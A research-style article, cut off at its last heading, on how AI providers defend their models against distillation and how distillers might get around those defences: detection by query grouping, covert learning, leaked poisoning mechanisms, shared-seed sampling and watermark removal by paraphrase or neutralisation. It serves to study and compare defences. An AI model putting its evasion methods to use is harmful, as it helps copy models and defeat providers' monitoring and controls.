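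Anthropic mostly describes countermeasures that block distillers. It groups suspicious accounts by the organisation behind them, uses classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and bans accounts when it is confident. It can also require proof of identity, and it summarises Claude's reasoning for all users. In February the company said it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without harming customers, but neither post reports a test of selective poisoning.

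A distiller whose accounts are banned learns immediately which ones the provider has found. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. A distiller receiving subtle poison might instead continue to pay for bad data. This advantage over bans shrinks as the poison gets stronger, because severe damage is easier to notice. The provider therefore has to trade it off against the main attraction of selective poisoning, which is being able to use stronger poison.

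A provider can also target particular subjects instead of particular accounts. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on copying the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5 because the model's safeguards interfered. Javaheri and colleagues consider such restrictions sensible where the risk justifies the inconvenience to honest specialists. They are harder to justify for mathematics or ordinary programming. The distillers also moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

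### A theoretical limit on watching queries

In 2023 Karchmer proved a limit on defences that try to detect copying from the distribution of a client's queries, which bears on whether a better detector could still find distillers who use ordinary-looking queries. The theorem requires such a defence to be complete, meaning that honest clients can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it catches and stops clients who are trying to copy the model.

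A defence that met both requirements could offer a provable guarantee. To avoid detection, a distiller would have to send queries that looked like an honest client's. For some models, learning from the answers to such queries is believed to be computationally infeasible, so the distiller would fail.

Karchmer showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence of this type can meet both requirements for every model that a reasonably small decision tree can represent. (A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests on the input.) The assumption concerns a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. Someone chooses a secret string of bits, s, and publishes many random strings a, each with a bit

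$$b=\langle a,s\rangle+e \pmod 2.$$

The product ⟨a, s⟩ counts the positions where both strings contain a 1. The noise e is usually 0, but when it is 1 it flips the result. If s = 1011 and a = 1101, the strings share a 1 in two positions, an even number, so b is 0 when e is 0 and 1 when e is 1. Without noise, anyone could find s by solving linear equations. Cryptographers believe that noise makes the problem very hard and makes the published bits look random to anyone who doesn't know s. The theorem assumes a strong version of this, that the problem remains hard even for computations whose running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of s.

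A distiller can exploit this apparent randomness with a technique called covert learning. It chooses informative queries, disguises them as random ones, and uses a secret to interpret the answers. An efficient detector can't distinguish these queries from an honest client's, so it must flag both at nearly the same rate. If the provider tolerates false alarms for 1% of honest clients, it will catch only about 1% of such distillers, so its poisoning will be no more selective than choosing clients at random.

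Another version of covert learning covers the case where someone alters the answers. The learner has some additional examples to check against and may stop if it detects an altered answer. In this setting, poisoning could interrupt the copying but would not secretly mislead the distiller.

The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't imply that existing detectors fail against existing distillers. It applies to decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and the disguised queries have to resemble a well-defined random distribution. Researchers have extended the technique to distributions in which each part of the input varies independently, though only for a narrower class of models. Words in a conversation depend heavily on one another, so the same method wouldn't produce convincing prompts.

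The result also doesn't cover evidence from outside the queries, such as a stolen credit card or a failed identity check. The detection methods Anthropic describes rely partly on such evidence. But a distiller can forward requests from real customers, as Moonshot allegedly did, which disguises its queries in much the same way as covert learning without any cryptography.

### Judging related queries together

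Javaheri and colleagues argue for what they call batch-level defence, in which a provider judges groups of related queries, because a single response gives it too little information. A mathematician and a distiller may ask for the same proof, and removing steps from it would harm both. If the provider leaves enough information for the mathematician, the distiller can probably learn from it too, especially with further training.

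A group of queries can reveal a pattern that a single query doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

A simplified example shows how quickly the evidence grows with the number of queries. Suppose some feature appears in 2% of honest queries and 4% of a distiller's. One query with the feature is very weak evidence. But in a group of 1,000 queries, about 20 would have the feature if the group were honest and about 40 if it came from a distiller. If the detector flagged every group with at least 30, it would wrongly flag about 2% of honest groups and miss about 4% of distillers' groups. With 5,000 queries per group and a threshold of 150, it would almost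 never make either mistake.

But this only works if the provider knows which queries belong together. In 56 queries, the average per account in the ten-day Moonshot operation, an honest account would contain about one example of the feature and a distiller's account about two. Javaheri and colleagues name the use of many accounts in different locations as a main obstacle. Libon and colleagues cite OpenAI's similar allegation that DeepSeek sent its queries through intermediaries to avoid detection.

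Grouping can also flag innocent users. A company might run the same customer-service prompt thousands of times a day from many accounts, or a university might give a whole class the same exercises. These groups are coordinated and repetitive for innocent reasons. The simplified example treats each query as independent, but a mistake here would affect the whole company or class at once. If an intermediary mixes distillation with unrelated requests, the provider may correctly identify the network and still poison the outputs that honest users receive through it.

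The provider also has to find the group early. Javaheri and colleagues think that existing batch-level methods probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. Google says it recognised the attack against it in real time, which may be an exception, but it doesn't say whether it judged the prompts together. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then MiniMax had already collected millions of responses.

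Suppose a campaign runs at a constant rate for ten days, and the provider starts poisoning after seven. The distiller already has 70% of its data by then, all of it clean. Style steering did serious harm only when it affected at least 75% of the traces. If other poisons are similar, the provider would have to start within the first two and a half days. A distiller who noticed the change could also discard everything collected after it.

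Batch-level detection might still be worth developing for other reasons. Javaheri and colleagues point out that it could catch people who send many queries to find a way around a model's safety rules, and companies that use a rival's model to grade their own model's answers. Poisoned reasoning might not affect the grading, since the company may need only the score. To disrupt the grading, the provider would have to return wrong scores, and an honest customer flagged by mistake would receive them too.

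## Secret and changing defences

A provider can try to make a defence last longer by hiding how it works or by changing it regularly. Secrecy makes it harder for a distiller to learn what to remove, and regular changes limit how much text that knowledge applies to. Neither helps much against a distiller who doesn't need to know how the defence works. For example, the script that Libon and colleagues used to delete repetitions worked without any information about the defence.

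### Hidden methods and secret keys

A provider can hide the whole method, or it can let the method become public and hide only a key, a short secret value that determines what the method does in each case. Cryptographers strongly prefer to rely on a key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Many employees know a company's methods, and software that contains them can leak. A key is usually easy to replace after a leak, whereas replacing a method takes research.

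Researchers have tried the same idea on image classifiers. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a public algorithm that uses a secret key to alter each picture before the classifier processes it. The aim was to prevent attackers from fooling the classifier with small changes to a picture. According to *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* (2021), such defences worked against attacks that calculate gradients through the model, but failed against attacks that try inputs and observe the results, because those attacks don't need the key.

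Poisoning has a similar weakness. Unlike an encrypted message, which should look random to anyone without the key, a poisoned response has to stay readable for customers. A distiller can therefore delete an irrelevant digression without knowing which key produced it. A key is more useful against an attack like D-DAE, in which the distiller runs a known defence on its own models and learns to reverse it. If the defence used a secret key, the distiller would have to learn from examples made with other keys, and the resulting repair might not work on the provider's responses.

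Antidistillation sampling wasn't designed around a key. Its code is public, but a provider using it could keep its proxy student and its choice of protected task secret. Even so, a different proxy would probably still produce stray words and long repetitions, the faults a distiller looks for.

### The Claude Code leak

A leak in March 2026 showed how easily a provider can lose a hidden method. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 31 March that Anthropic had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. This programming tool runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's models. Trend Micro says copies spread within hours across thousands of repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic blamed human error, withdrew the package and sent takedown notices.

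The developer alex000kim (2026) read the code that day and found a setting intended to spoil distillation. When it was on, the tool sent Anthropic's server a request to add definitions of fake tools to the model's instructions. A tool definition describes an action available to the model, such as opening a file. The fake definitions would then pollute the data of anyone who recorded the traffic to train a competing model. A second mechanism replaced the text the model wrote between tool uses with a summary and a signature that allowed the original to be restored later.

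The leaked code doesn't establish that providers already use such defences on their products, although Libon and colleagues cite it as evidence of this. Anthropic could turn the fake tools on or off remotely, and the code doesn't show which setting was in use. According to alex000kim, the summaries applied only to the company's own staff. The code also doesn't show how much either mechanism would harm a student model.

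The leak made both mechanisms much easier to defeat. alex000kim estimated that a serious distiller could find ways around them after about an hour of reading. A distiller could also check traffic it had recorded earlier against the leaked code. The code has to include every built-in tool that really works, so a built-in tool that appears in the recordings but not in the code is probably fake. Anthropic can design a replacement, but it won't protect data that distillers already have.

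According to Trend Micro, Anthropic said that no credentials had leaked, so a key stored on the company's servers would probably have stayed secret too. But the key wouldn't have helped much in this case. Even if it had selected the fake tools, a distiller could have identified them by comparing them with the real ones.

A distiller may also be able to identify a hidden defence without a leak. Jiang suggests asking the same question repeatedly to look for alterations, or checking whether the reasoning is missing. Jiang didn't test either check, but both need only ordinary access to the service.

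### What the key depends on

A provider can change the key over time, give each customer a different one, or derive a new version of the poison for each request or prompt. The choice affects what a distiller can learn by repeating a question:

| Version depends on | Same prompt twice, one account | Same prompt, two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Same version until the next change | Same version at any given time |
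| Customer | Same version | Usually different versions |
| Request | Usually different versions | Usually different versions |
| Prompt | Same version | Same version |

Changing the key over time limits how much text a distiller can clean with one discovered key. Using different keys for different customers stops one discovered key from exposing everyone's outputs, but a distiller with several accounts can compare the versions its accounts receive. One account is enough if the version depends on the request, but if it depends only on the prompt, repeating the question reveals no other version.

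Ngo and Chattopadhyay use a key to switch between their four writing styles. For each suspicious request, the provider combines a secret key K with details of the request, m, such as the user ID and the time:

$$s=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,m),\qquad k=\mathrm{PRNG}(s)\in\{1,2,3,4\}$$

HMAC is a standard keyed hash function whose output, s, nobody can predict without K. A random number generator seeded with s then picks style k. If m contained only the user ID, a given customer would always get the same style. Including the time changes the style between requests, even when the prompt is identical.

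The key prevents a distiller from predicting the next style, but the distiller can read the response to see which style the provider used. It could also ask twice and keep the less harmful response. The general rewriting instruction described earlier largely undid the defence without mentioning any of the styles. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's main experiments don't test whether a switching defence is harder to work out than a fixed one, so the benefit they claim for switching is still a hypothesis.

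That is the closest test so far. No published experiment appears to test whether a distiller can recover from poison that the provider varies over time or between customers.

### Why old outputs don't expire

Moving-target defence comes from computer security. The defender keeps reconfiguring a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it, such as a map of the network, goes out of date. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) applies this idea to image classifiers by creating several variants of one classifier with slightly different weights and retraining each of them. To fool the classifier, an attacker needs an image that works on the variant in use at that moment.

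A distiller doesn't face this deadline, because it can store outputs from every version of a poison and clean them later. What it learns in June about the March version can still help it clean the text it collected in March.

Moving-target defences against weight theft have a similar problem. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a provider that regularly rearranges a model's weights, without changing what the model does, to stop a thief from matching up weights copied at different times. The thief can defeat this by converting every copy to the same standard order, without knowing how the provider rearranged it. A rewriter that turns several poisoned styles into plain prose works similarly.

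Some invented numbers show what rotation might cost a distiller that does have to study each version separately. Suppose it collects 100,000 traces, spread evenly over ten versions of a poison, and needs 2,000 traces to learn how to clean each version. It spends 20,000 traces, or 20% of its collection, on adapting. In general, with v versions, m traces needed for each and n traces in total,

$$\text{share spent on adapting}=\frac{vm}{n}.$$

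| Versions | Traces from each version | Share spent on adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 25 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100% |

Ten versions would therefore inconvenience the distiller but still leave it with 80,000 traces to clean and train on. The 20% figure may be too high, because the distiller can often clean the traces it has studied and train on those too.

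The adversary would need fewer traces if the versions were related. If it took 2,000 traces to understand the first version and 200 for each of the nine later ones, the total would be 3,800, or 3.8% of the collection. Some methods work the same way on every version, such as the reweighting student that Allouah and colleagues tested, which scores each trace by its effect on training.

The calculation also assumes that the distiller knows which version produced each trace. If the versions change on unannounced dates, the distiller could look for sudden shifts in the traces' length or vocabulary. If each customer has a separate key, the distiller can easily sort the traces by account. Sorting is harder if the version changes with every request and leaves no obvious sign, because the distiller would have to identify the version from a single trace.

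Customer keys could be much more effective against a distiller who makes few requests from each account. The accounts in Moonshot's alleged ten-day operation averaged 56 requests each, far below the 2,000 traces in the example. If every account received an unrelated poison, the distiller would never see enough of one version to study it. But the provider would need more than 5,000 poisons that were all harmful and had little in common, and no existing method comes close to this. The distiller could also send more requests through fewer accounts, at a higher risk of a ban.

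The provider also has to test each new version, because even changing the proxy student can require a different strength. A provider that rotated its settings automatically could easily release a version that harmed customers too much or had no effect on students.

Finally, the example assumes that a distiller who understands the poison can undo it. TARS, the method in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, deletes sentences, and knowing how it chooses them doesn't bring them back. Because the protection comes from the missing information rather than from secrecy, changing the deletion rule every month might add very little.

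### Averaging out random changes

A distiller can sometimes remove random changes without learning anything about how the provider made them. Suppose an image classifier's provider adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each probability it returns. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 answers for the same image reduces the standard deviation to 0.04.

Correlated errors are harder to remove because they tend to point in the same direction. If each error has standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation r, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of

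$$\sigma\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{n}}.$$

| Answers averaged | Independent errors, r = 0 | Partly shared, r = 0.5 | Identical errors, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the error never falls below 0.14, however often the distiller asks.

A distiller can ask a question several times and keep the answer most responses agree on, even though sentences can't be averaged like numbers. Training also has an averaging effect, because a student sees thousands of traces and unrelated errors push its weights in different directions. This may help explain why wrong responses did so little harm to Jiang's student.

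Rotating the poison makes its pattern harder for a distiller to learn, but could also weaken it, because frequent changes behave more like independent errors, which average out. Fixed poison survives averaging but gives the distiller plenty of time to learn the pattern. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests, the distractor style alone harmed one student much more than the mix of four styles did. That fits the idea that rotation weakens the poison, but the other styles may have been less harmful to this student.

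### Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling

A defence can also use correlated randomness without adding errors. LADS, the method introduced in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and controls the random numbers used to sample from them. It is designed to counter a distiller who spreads queries over many accounts to avoid detection.

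Suppose a teacher starts its answer with "First" 50% of the time, "Let" 30% and "We" 20%. It can choose among them by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.5 gives "First", anything from 0.5 to 0.8 gives "Let", and the rest gives "We". A draw of 0.43 gives "First", and it still does if a slightly reworded prompt lowers the probability of "First" to 46%. Using the same random numbers for two similar prompts therefore tends to produce similar answers, at least until the texts diverge.

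LADS handles each request as follows:

1. A private function sorts the prompt into a bucket of prompts with similar meanings.
2. The provider adds one to its count of this account's requests in that bucket.
3. The bucket and the count determine a seed, which a generator with a secret key turns into random numbers.
4. The teacher uses those numbers to generate its response in the usual way.

The seed doesn't depend on who is asking, so different accounts go through the same seeds in the same order:

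| Request | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| First geometry question | Seed G1 | Seed G1 |
| Second geometry question | Seed G2 | Seed G2 |
| First history question | Seed H1 | Seed H1 |

A user with only one account never gets the same seed twice. Each response follows the teacher's normal probabilities, and repeating a question gives an independent answer. The user therefore can't distinguish the service from an undefended one, which is why Diao and colleagues call the method lossless.

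Users who compare answers could still notice it. If two pupils each entered the same essay prompt as their first request in that bucket, they would get the same essay. Diao and colleagues mention a similar problem for researchers who legitimately use many accounts, and recommend giving them separate access without shared seeds.

A distiller who pools many accounts collects far less variety than expected. In the simplest case, the generator takes no prompt, and K accounts that share seeds and make T requests each all receive the same T outputs. The standard bound on the gap between the student's loss on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, instead of 1/√(KT) as it would with independent outputs. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times larger than it would be if the outputs were independent. Replacing banned accounts doesn't help, because every new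 account starts from the first seeds.

When users do send prompts, the rate becomes 1/√(NT), where N is the number of buckets that the distiller's task covers, plus terms that allow for differences between the prompts in a bucket. The theory therefore predicts strong protection only if N is much smaller than K, as when hundreds of accounts ask about a very narrow subject. The result for prompts is also only an upper bound on the gap. Raising that bound doesn't prove that a student will do worse, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

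### Tests of shared randomness

Diao and colleagues first tested LADS on image generators. They simulated 50 accounts that collected a million pictures, and trained a small student model on them. A share α of the random noise came from the shared seed and the rest was fresh. Each prompt went to its correct bucket with probability β and otherwise to a random one. They scored the student's pictures by Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical comparison with real photographs in which lower scores are better.

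| α and β | Student of larger teacher | Student of smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 25.9 |

The pictures that a single user received scored 2.1 with the larger teacher and 3.5 with the smaller one. The defence had a large effect on students only when nearly all the noise was shared and nearly all the prompts were in the right bucket. Because these two settings rose together, the results don't show how much sorting errors alone would weaken the protection.

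The language test used Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher. For each training question, the teacher wrote nine rewordings and then answered all ten versions. Under LADS, versions in the same bucket shared a seed with probability 0.7. The students' accuracy was as follows:

| Test and student | Before distillation | Independent responses | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
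| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

Shared seeds removed between 19% and 44% of what the students had gained from distillation. (For GSM8K, the paper's text gives gains of 11.2 and 35.1 points under LADS, but the accuracies in its table imply 19.1 and 36.4.) This protection is modest, but unlike most poisoning, it does not reduce accuracy for customers.

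The comparison does not include a student trained on only one response per question. That baseline would show whether shared seeds do more than cancel the value of the nine extra responses. If that is all they do, a distiller with plenty of different questions would lose little.

### How a distiller could avoid shared seeds

The only complication in these tests was imperfect sorting of prompts. Diao and colleagues didn't test a distiller who tried to avoid the defence, though they describe two ways to avoid it. The distiller could send similar prompts through the same account, or reword them so that they fall into different buckets. Diao and colleagues think working out the buckets would be very hard, but acknowledge that this difficulty isn't a security guarantee.

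A distiller may not need to know the buckets to send similar prompts through one account. Every account receives independent answers, so the distiller could send all ten versions of a question through the same account and get ten independent responses. For a larger collection, it could group prompts by topic with an ordinary language tool and assign different topics to different accounts.

Suppose 50 accounts send 200 requests each, on a task that covers ten buckets. If every account divides its requests evenly, it sends 20 to each bucket, and the 10,000 responses use only 200 different seeds. If each account keeps to one bucket, five accounts share each bucket and the responses use 2,000 seeds. If the task covers 50 buckets, each account can have its own, so all 10,000 responses are independent and LADS gives no protection.

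The distiller could also use the counts to work out where the buckets are. It sends prompt A from one new account, and prompt B followed by prompt A from another. If the two responses to A are identical, B was in a different bucket. If they differ, B probably used up the first seed in A's bucket. Mixing in some fresh randomness would make this test less reliable, but it would also weaken the defence.

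LADS works best if its key stays secret and fixed. Changing the key would help the distiller, because each bucket and count would then give new random numbers. The distiller could open new accounts, repeat its questions and collect another independent set of responses.

### An ensemble with a secret selector

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, also used a fixed secret, but to choose which model answers. They trained five image classifiers to agree on pictures like their training data and disagree on unrelated ones. A secret function assigns each picture to one of the five, so a distiller who sends the same picture again gets the same answer.

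The combined answers to unrelated pictures change abruptly from one picture to the next, so the student has no consistent pattern to learn. The ensemble lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than half a point. The defence depended on training the five classifiers to disagree, which reduced a student's accuracy on MNIST from 88.0% to 51.3%.

A distiller could defeat the ensemble by getting answers from all five classifiers and averaging them. The secret function therefore has to give the same result when someone crops, rotates or recolours a picture slightly. Kariyappa and colleagues built it from a small classifier trained on a secret task, because such a classifier's decisions rarely change under small edits. They then tested a distiller who made five heavily altered copies of each picture and averaged the answers:

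| Dataset | Single classifier | Ensemble | Ensemble, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 34.8% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.9% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

Averaging recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on MNIST and Flowers-17, and over 80% on CIFAR-100. It didn't help on the other two datasets. The attack took five times as many queries, which might expose the distiller, but it didn't require the secret function.

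This kind of attack might be easier against a language model. Heavy editing can make a picture unrecognisable, but a distiller can reword a mathematics problem in many ways without changing its answer. The models in an ensemble would also be less able to disagree, because the distiller can ask the same ordinary questions as customers, and every model has to answer those correctly.

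## How watermarks compare

Watermarks also depend on a secret key, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly than poison that changes. They have tried removing a watermark, working out its rules from queries, and training a student on text made with different keys. Watermarking is easier than poisoning, however, because a watermark only has to leave a pattern that the provider can find later.

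### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the teacher chooses a token, a program uses the secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes with the previous token. The program then adds a constant δ to the teacher's raw score for every green token, so the teacher picks green tokens more often.

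If the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25) and its tokens have a combined probability of 25%, setting δ = 2 raises that probability to 71%. But if the teacher assigns 99% probability to a red token, the same δ raises the green tokens' combined probability only from 1% to 7%. The watermark therefore shows mainly where several words would do equally well, which is rare in a line of arithmetic.

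To test a text of T tokens, the key holder recreates the green list at each position, counts the green tokens, |s|_G, and calculates

$$z=\frac{|s|_G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance. For example, if 80 of 200 tokens are green and γ = 0.25, the count expected by chance is 50 with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is about 4.9.

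If the count followed a normal distribution, unwatermarked text would reach this score about once in two million cases. The binomial distribution gives a probability closer to one in 450,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the z-test produced more false alarms than its theory allows. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), even the binomial test is exact only if the program colours each token independently, rather than fixing the size of the green list. Eighty green tokens are strong evidence on either calculation, but a provider that accuses a rival of copying must be able to defend the error rate it reports.

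### How a student inherits the pattern

The z-test identifies the source of a text, but a provider that suspects distillation may have only the finished student to examine. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that the student keeps a weak form of the watermark, an effect the paper calls radioactivity. If "small" is green after "the" and "little" is red, a student trained on the teacher's text learns to write "the small" slightly too often. It learns this only for combinations that appeared in its training data, because the green lists after different words are unrelated.

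Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and trained an older Llama model of the same size on them. The student's average benchmark score hardly changed when they varied the share of watermarked pairs, so the watermark didn't act as poison.

They reported the results as p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the student had never trained on watermarked text. The table shows the smallest share they tested that gave a p-value below about one in 100,000:

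| What the provider can examine | It has the distiller's responses on record | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights | 1% | 5% |
| Only the student's text | 1% | 10% |

The right-hand column is more realistic, since a distiller can hide by using thousands of accounts. In that case, the provider has to run the test on new watermarked text about similar subjects. If the provider has the student's weights, it can run this text through the student and read the probabilities of green tokens. Otherwise, it has to prompt the student and collect the output, which took roughly 10,000 queries.

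The provider also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The test prompts contain watermarked text, so a student that repeats part of a prompt can produce green tokens without having learned the watermark. When Sander and colleagues left such repetitions in, a student trained without watermarked data had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, so a provider relying on the test would almost certainly have accused an innocent developer. After they removed the repetitions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give.

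A poor guess about the training data can hide the watermark. In a test with Wikipedia articles, the student had trained on English text, and prompts in some other languages gave much weaker results. Sander and colleagues suggest testing several subjects or languages and combining the p-values by Fisher's method:

$$X=-2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i$$

If the student is innocent and the m tests are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Two tests that each give p = 0.02 have a combined p-value of about 0.0035.

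Further training doesn't easily remove the pattern. When 10% of a student's training data was watermarked, the test for the watermark gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. After a second round of fine-tuning, on human conversations, the p-value was still about 10⁻⁸.

### Antidistillation fingerprinting

The ordinary scheme favours every green token equally, including ones that a student would almost never write. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling to choose the tokens that would leave the strongest pattern in a student. In place of the loss on a protected task, they use L, the total probability that a proxy student gives to the green tokens. They also simplify the gradient calculation by assuming that all directions of change in the token scores matter about equally. The adjustment for token t is then

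$$\Delta_t=q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t\in S]-L\big),$$

where qₜ is the proxy's probability for the token and S is the green list. The term 𝟙[t ∈ S] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one.

Suppose the proxy gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and two red tokens 0.3 and 0.1. L is 0.6, so the adjustments are 0.20 and 0.04 for the green tokens and −0.18 and −0.06 for the red ones. The likelier green token gets five times the boost of the other. If the proxy is almost certain of one token, all the adjustments are close to zero. The method needs one forward pass through the proxy per token, half as many as antidistillation sampling.

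To test a student, the provider measures g, the average share of green tokens in its predictions after n different contexts. The p-value is

$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.5 and g = 0.52, a test with 1,000 contexts gives p = 0.45, which is no evidence, while 10,000 contexts give p = 0.0003. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray by chance without relying on the normal approximation. Xu and colleagues tested 100 students trained on clean outputs, and the false alarm rate never exceeded the formula's bound.

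The most realistic test by Xu and colleagues used the DeepSeek teacher and GSM8K problems. The student was a different model from the proxy, and the provider could see only the student's text. Fingerprinting identified 55% of the students trained on marked text, with no false alarms among the 100 clean students, while the green-list scheme identified 24%. However, they measured both rates on the same results they used to set the threshold, and no false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

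The teacher's accuracy was also only 67% with fingerprinting and 66% with green lists, compared with the high 80s without a defence in the other GSM8K experiments. Customers hardly notice a typical watermark, but the fingerprint loses that advantage at this strength.

These detection rates are poor compared with those of Sander and colleagues, probably because the student had far less to learn from. It made a single pass over solutions to 7,473 short arithmetic problems, and such solutions leave little choice of words. The test is also conservative because it uses Hoeffding's inequality. When Xu and colleagues mixed in unmarked responses, both methods became less reliable, and neither left a strong pattern when only a small share of the text was marked. This matters because they expect a provider to mark only the responses it sends to suspicious accounts, and its detector will miss some of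 those accounts.

### Planting a false fact

Ma and colleagues proposed a watermark alongside their poisoning method. A second model rewrites 10% of the traces and hides a meaningless statement in each, such as "x137 = 666". To test a student, the provider prompts it with "x137 =" and checks whether it continues with 666. This watermark doesn't depend on word frequencies.

They repeated the test 100 times for each student, with 5 or 20 prompts in each trial:

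| Student | Detected, 5 prompts | Detected, 20 prompts | False alarms, 5 prompts | False alarms, 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The green-list scheme never identified either Llama student, but identified the Qwen student in 88% of trials with 20 prompts. The comparison disadvantages green lists, which need thousands of queries to reveal a faint statistical preference, but it shows how much easier a planted fact is to test for. The teacher's accuracy rose slightly with the planted fact, whereas the green-list scheme lowered it from 89% to 71%.

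Ma and colleagues then tried to remove the planted fact by deleting the three tokens before and after every equals sign, by paraphrasing with Parrot, and by using a method designed to remove statistical watermarks. The fact stayed detectable each time, and the student's accuracy fell. The first result is surprising because those deletions should have destroyed "x137 = 666". Perhaps the rewriter sometimes stated the fact without an equals sign.

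None of these attacks involved searching for the statement itself. In 5,231 traces, "x137" would appear in about 520 unrelated arithmetic problems, so a distiller could find it by counting unusual strings. A provider could use a different statement for each group of traces, but each would then appear less often and the student might not learn it. Longer statements would cause fewer false alarms but would be easier to notice.

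### Removing an inherited watermark

*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to remove a statistical watermark. The first paraphrases the training text, and the second does so while avoiding tokens the watermark seems to favour. The third, neutralisation, corrects the student's word choices as it writes and leaves the training text unchanged.

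For neutralisation, the distiller compares the student's next-token probabilities before and after training. It averages them over many contexts that end in the same word, such as "the". What the student learned about particular subjects largely cancels out, leaving the preferences that depend only on that word. If a token has become more likely, its score is

$$d=\tfrac12\min\!\left(2,\ \frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}\right),$$

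and otherwise the score is zero. The distiller repeats this for different numbers of preceding tokens and subtracts a multiple of the combined score whenever the student chooses a token. It doesn't need to know the key or which watermark the provider used.

The teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, generated 200,000 questions and answers to train a Llama-7b student. These results are for a green-list watermark based on one previous token, tested on 30,000 tokens of the student's output. Before distillation, the student scored 2.64 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Preparation times are averages over several watermark settings.

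| Treatment | p-value | MT-Bench | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | – |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 31.8 hours |
| Targeted paraphrase | 0.74 | 2.94 | 37.1 hours |
| Neutralisation | 0.012 | 4.02 | 3.6 hours |

Targeted paraphrasing removed the watermark but also most of the benefit of distillation. Neutralisation kept the full benefit and took a tenth of the time, but it made responses slightly slower.

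Some of the watermark seems to survive neutralisation, although Pan and colleagues conclude that it is thoroughly removed. In their tests, the p-value fell from 0.099 with 10,000 tokens to 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000. A small but constant surplus of green tokens would produce this decline, because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If the decline continued, 300,000 tokens would give a z of about 7 and a p-value of about one in a trillion. Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens in their tests of text alone. The distiller could respond by strengthening the correction, but this might start to harm the student's writing.

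Neutralisation also works only while the distiller controls how the student generates text. If a company publishes its student's weights, they still contain the inherited pattern, and the provider can test for it by running the student without the correction.

### Working out the rules from queries

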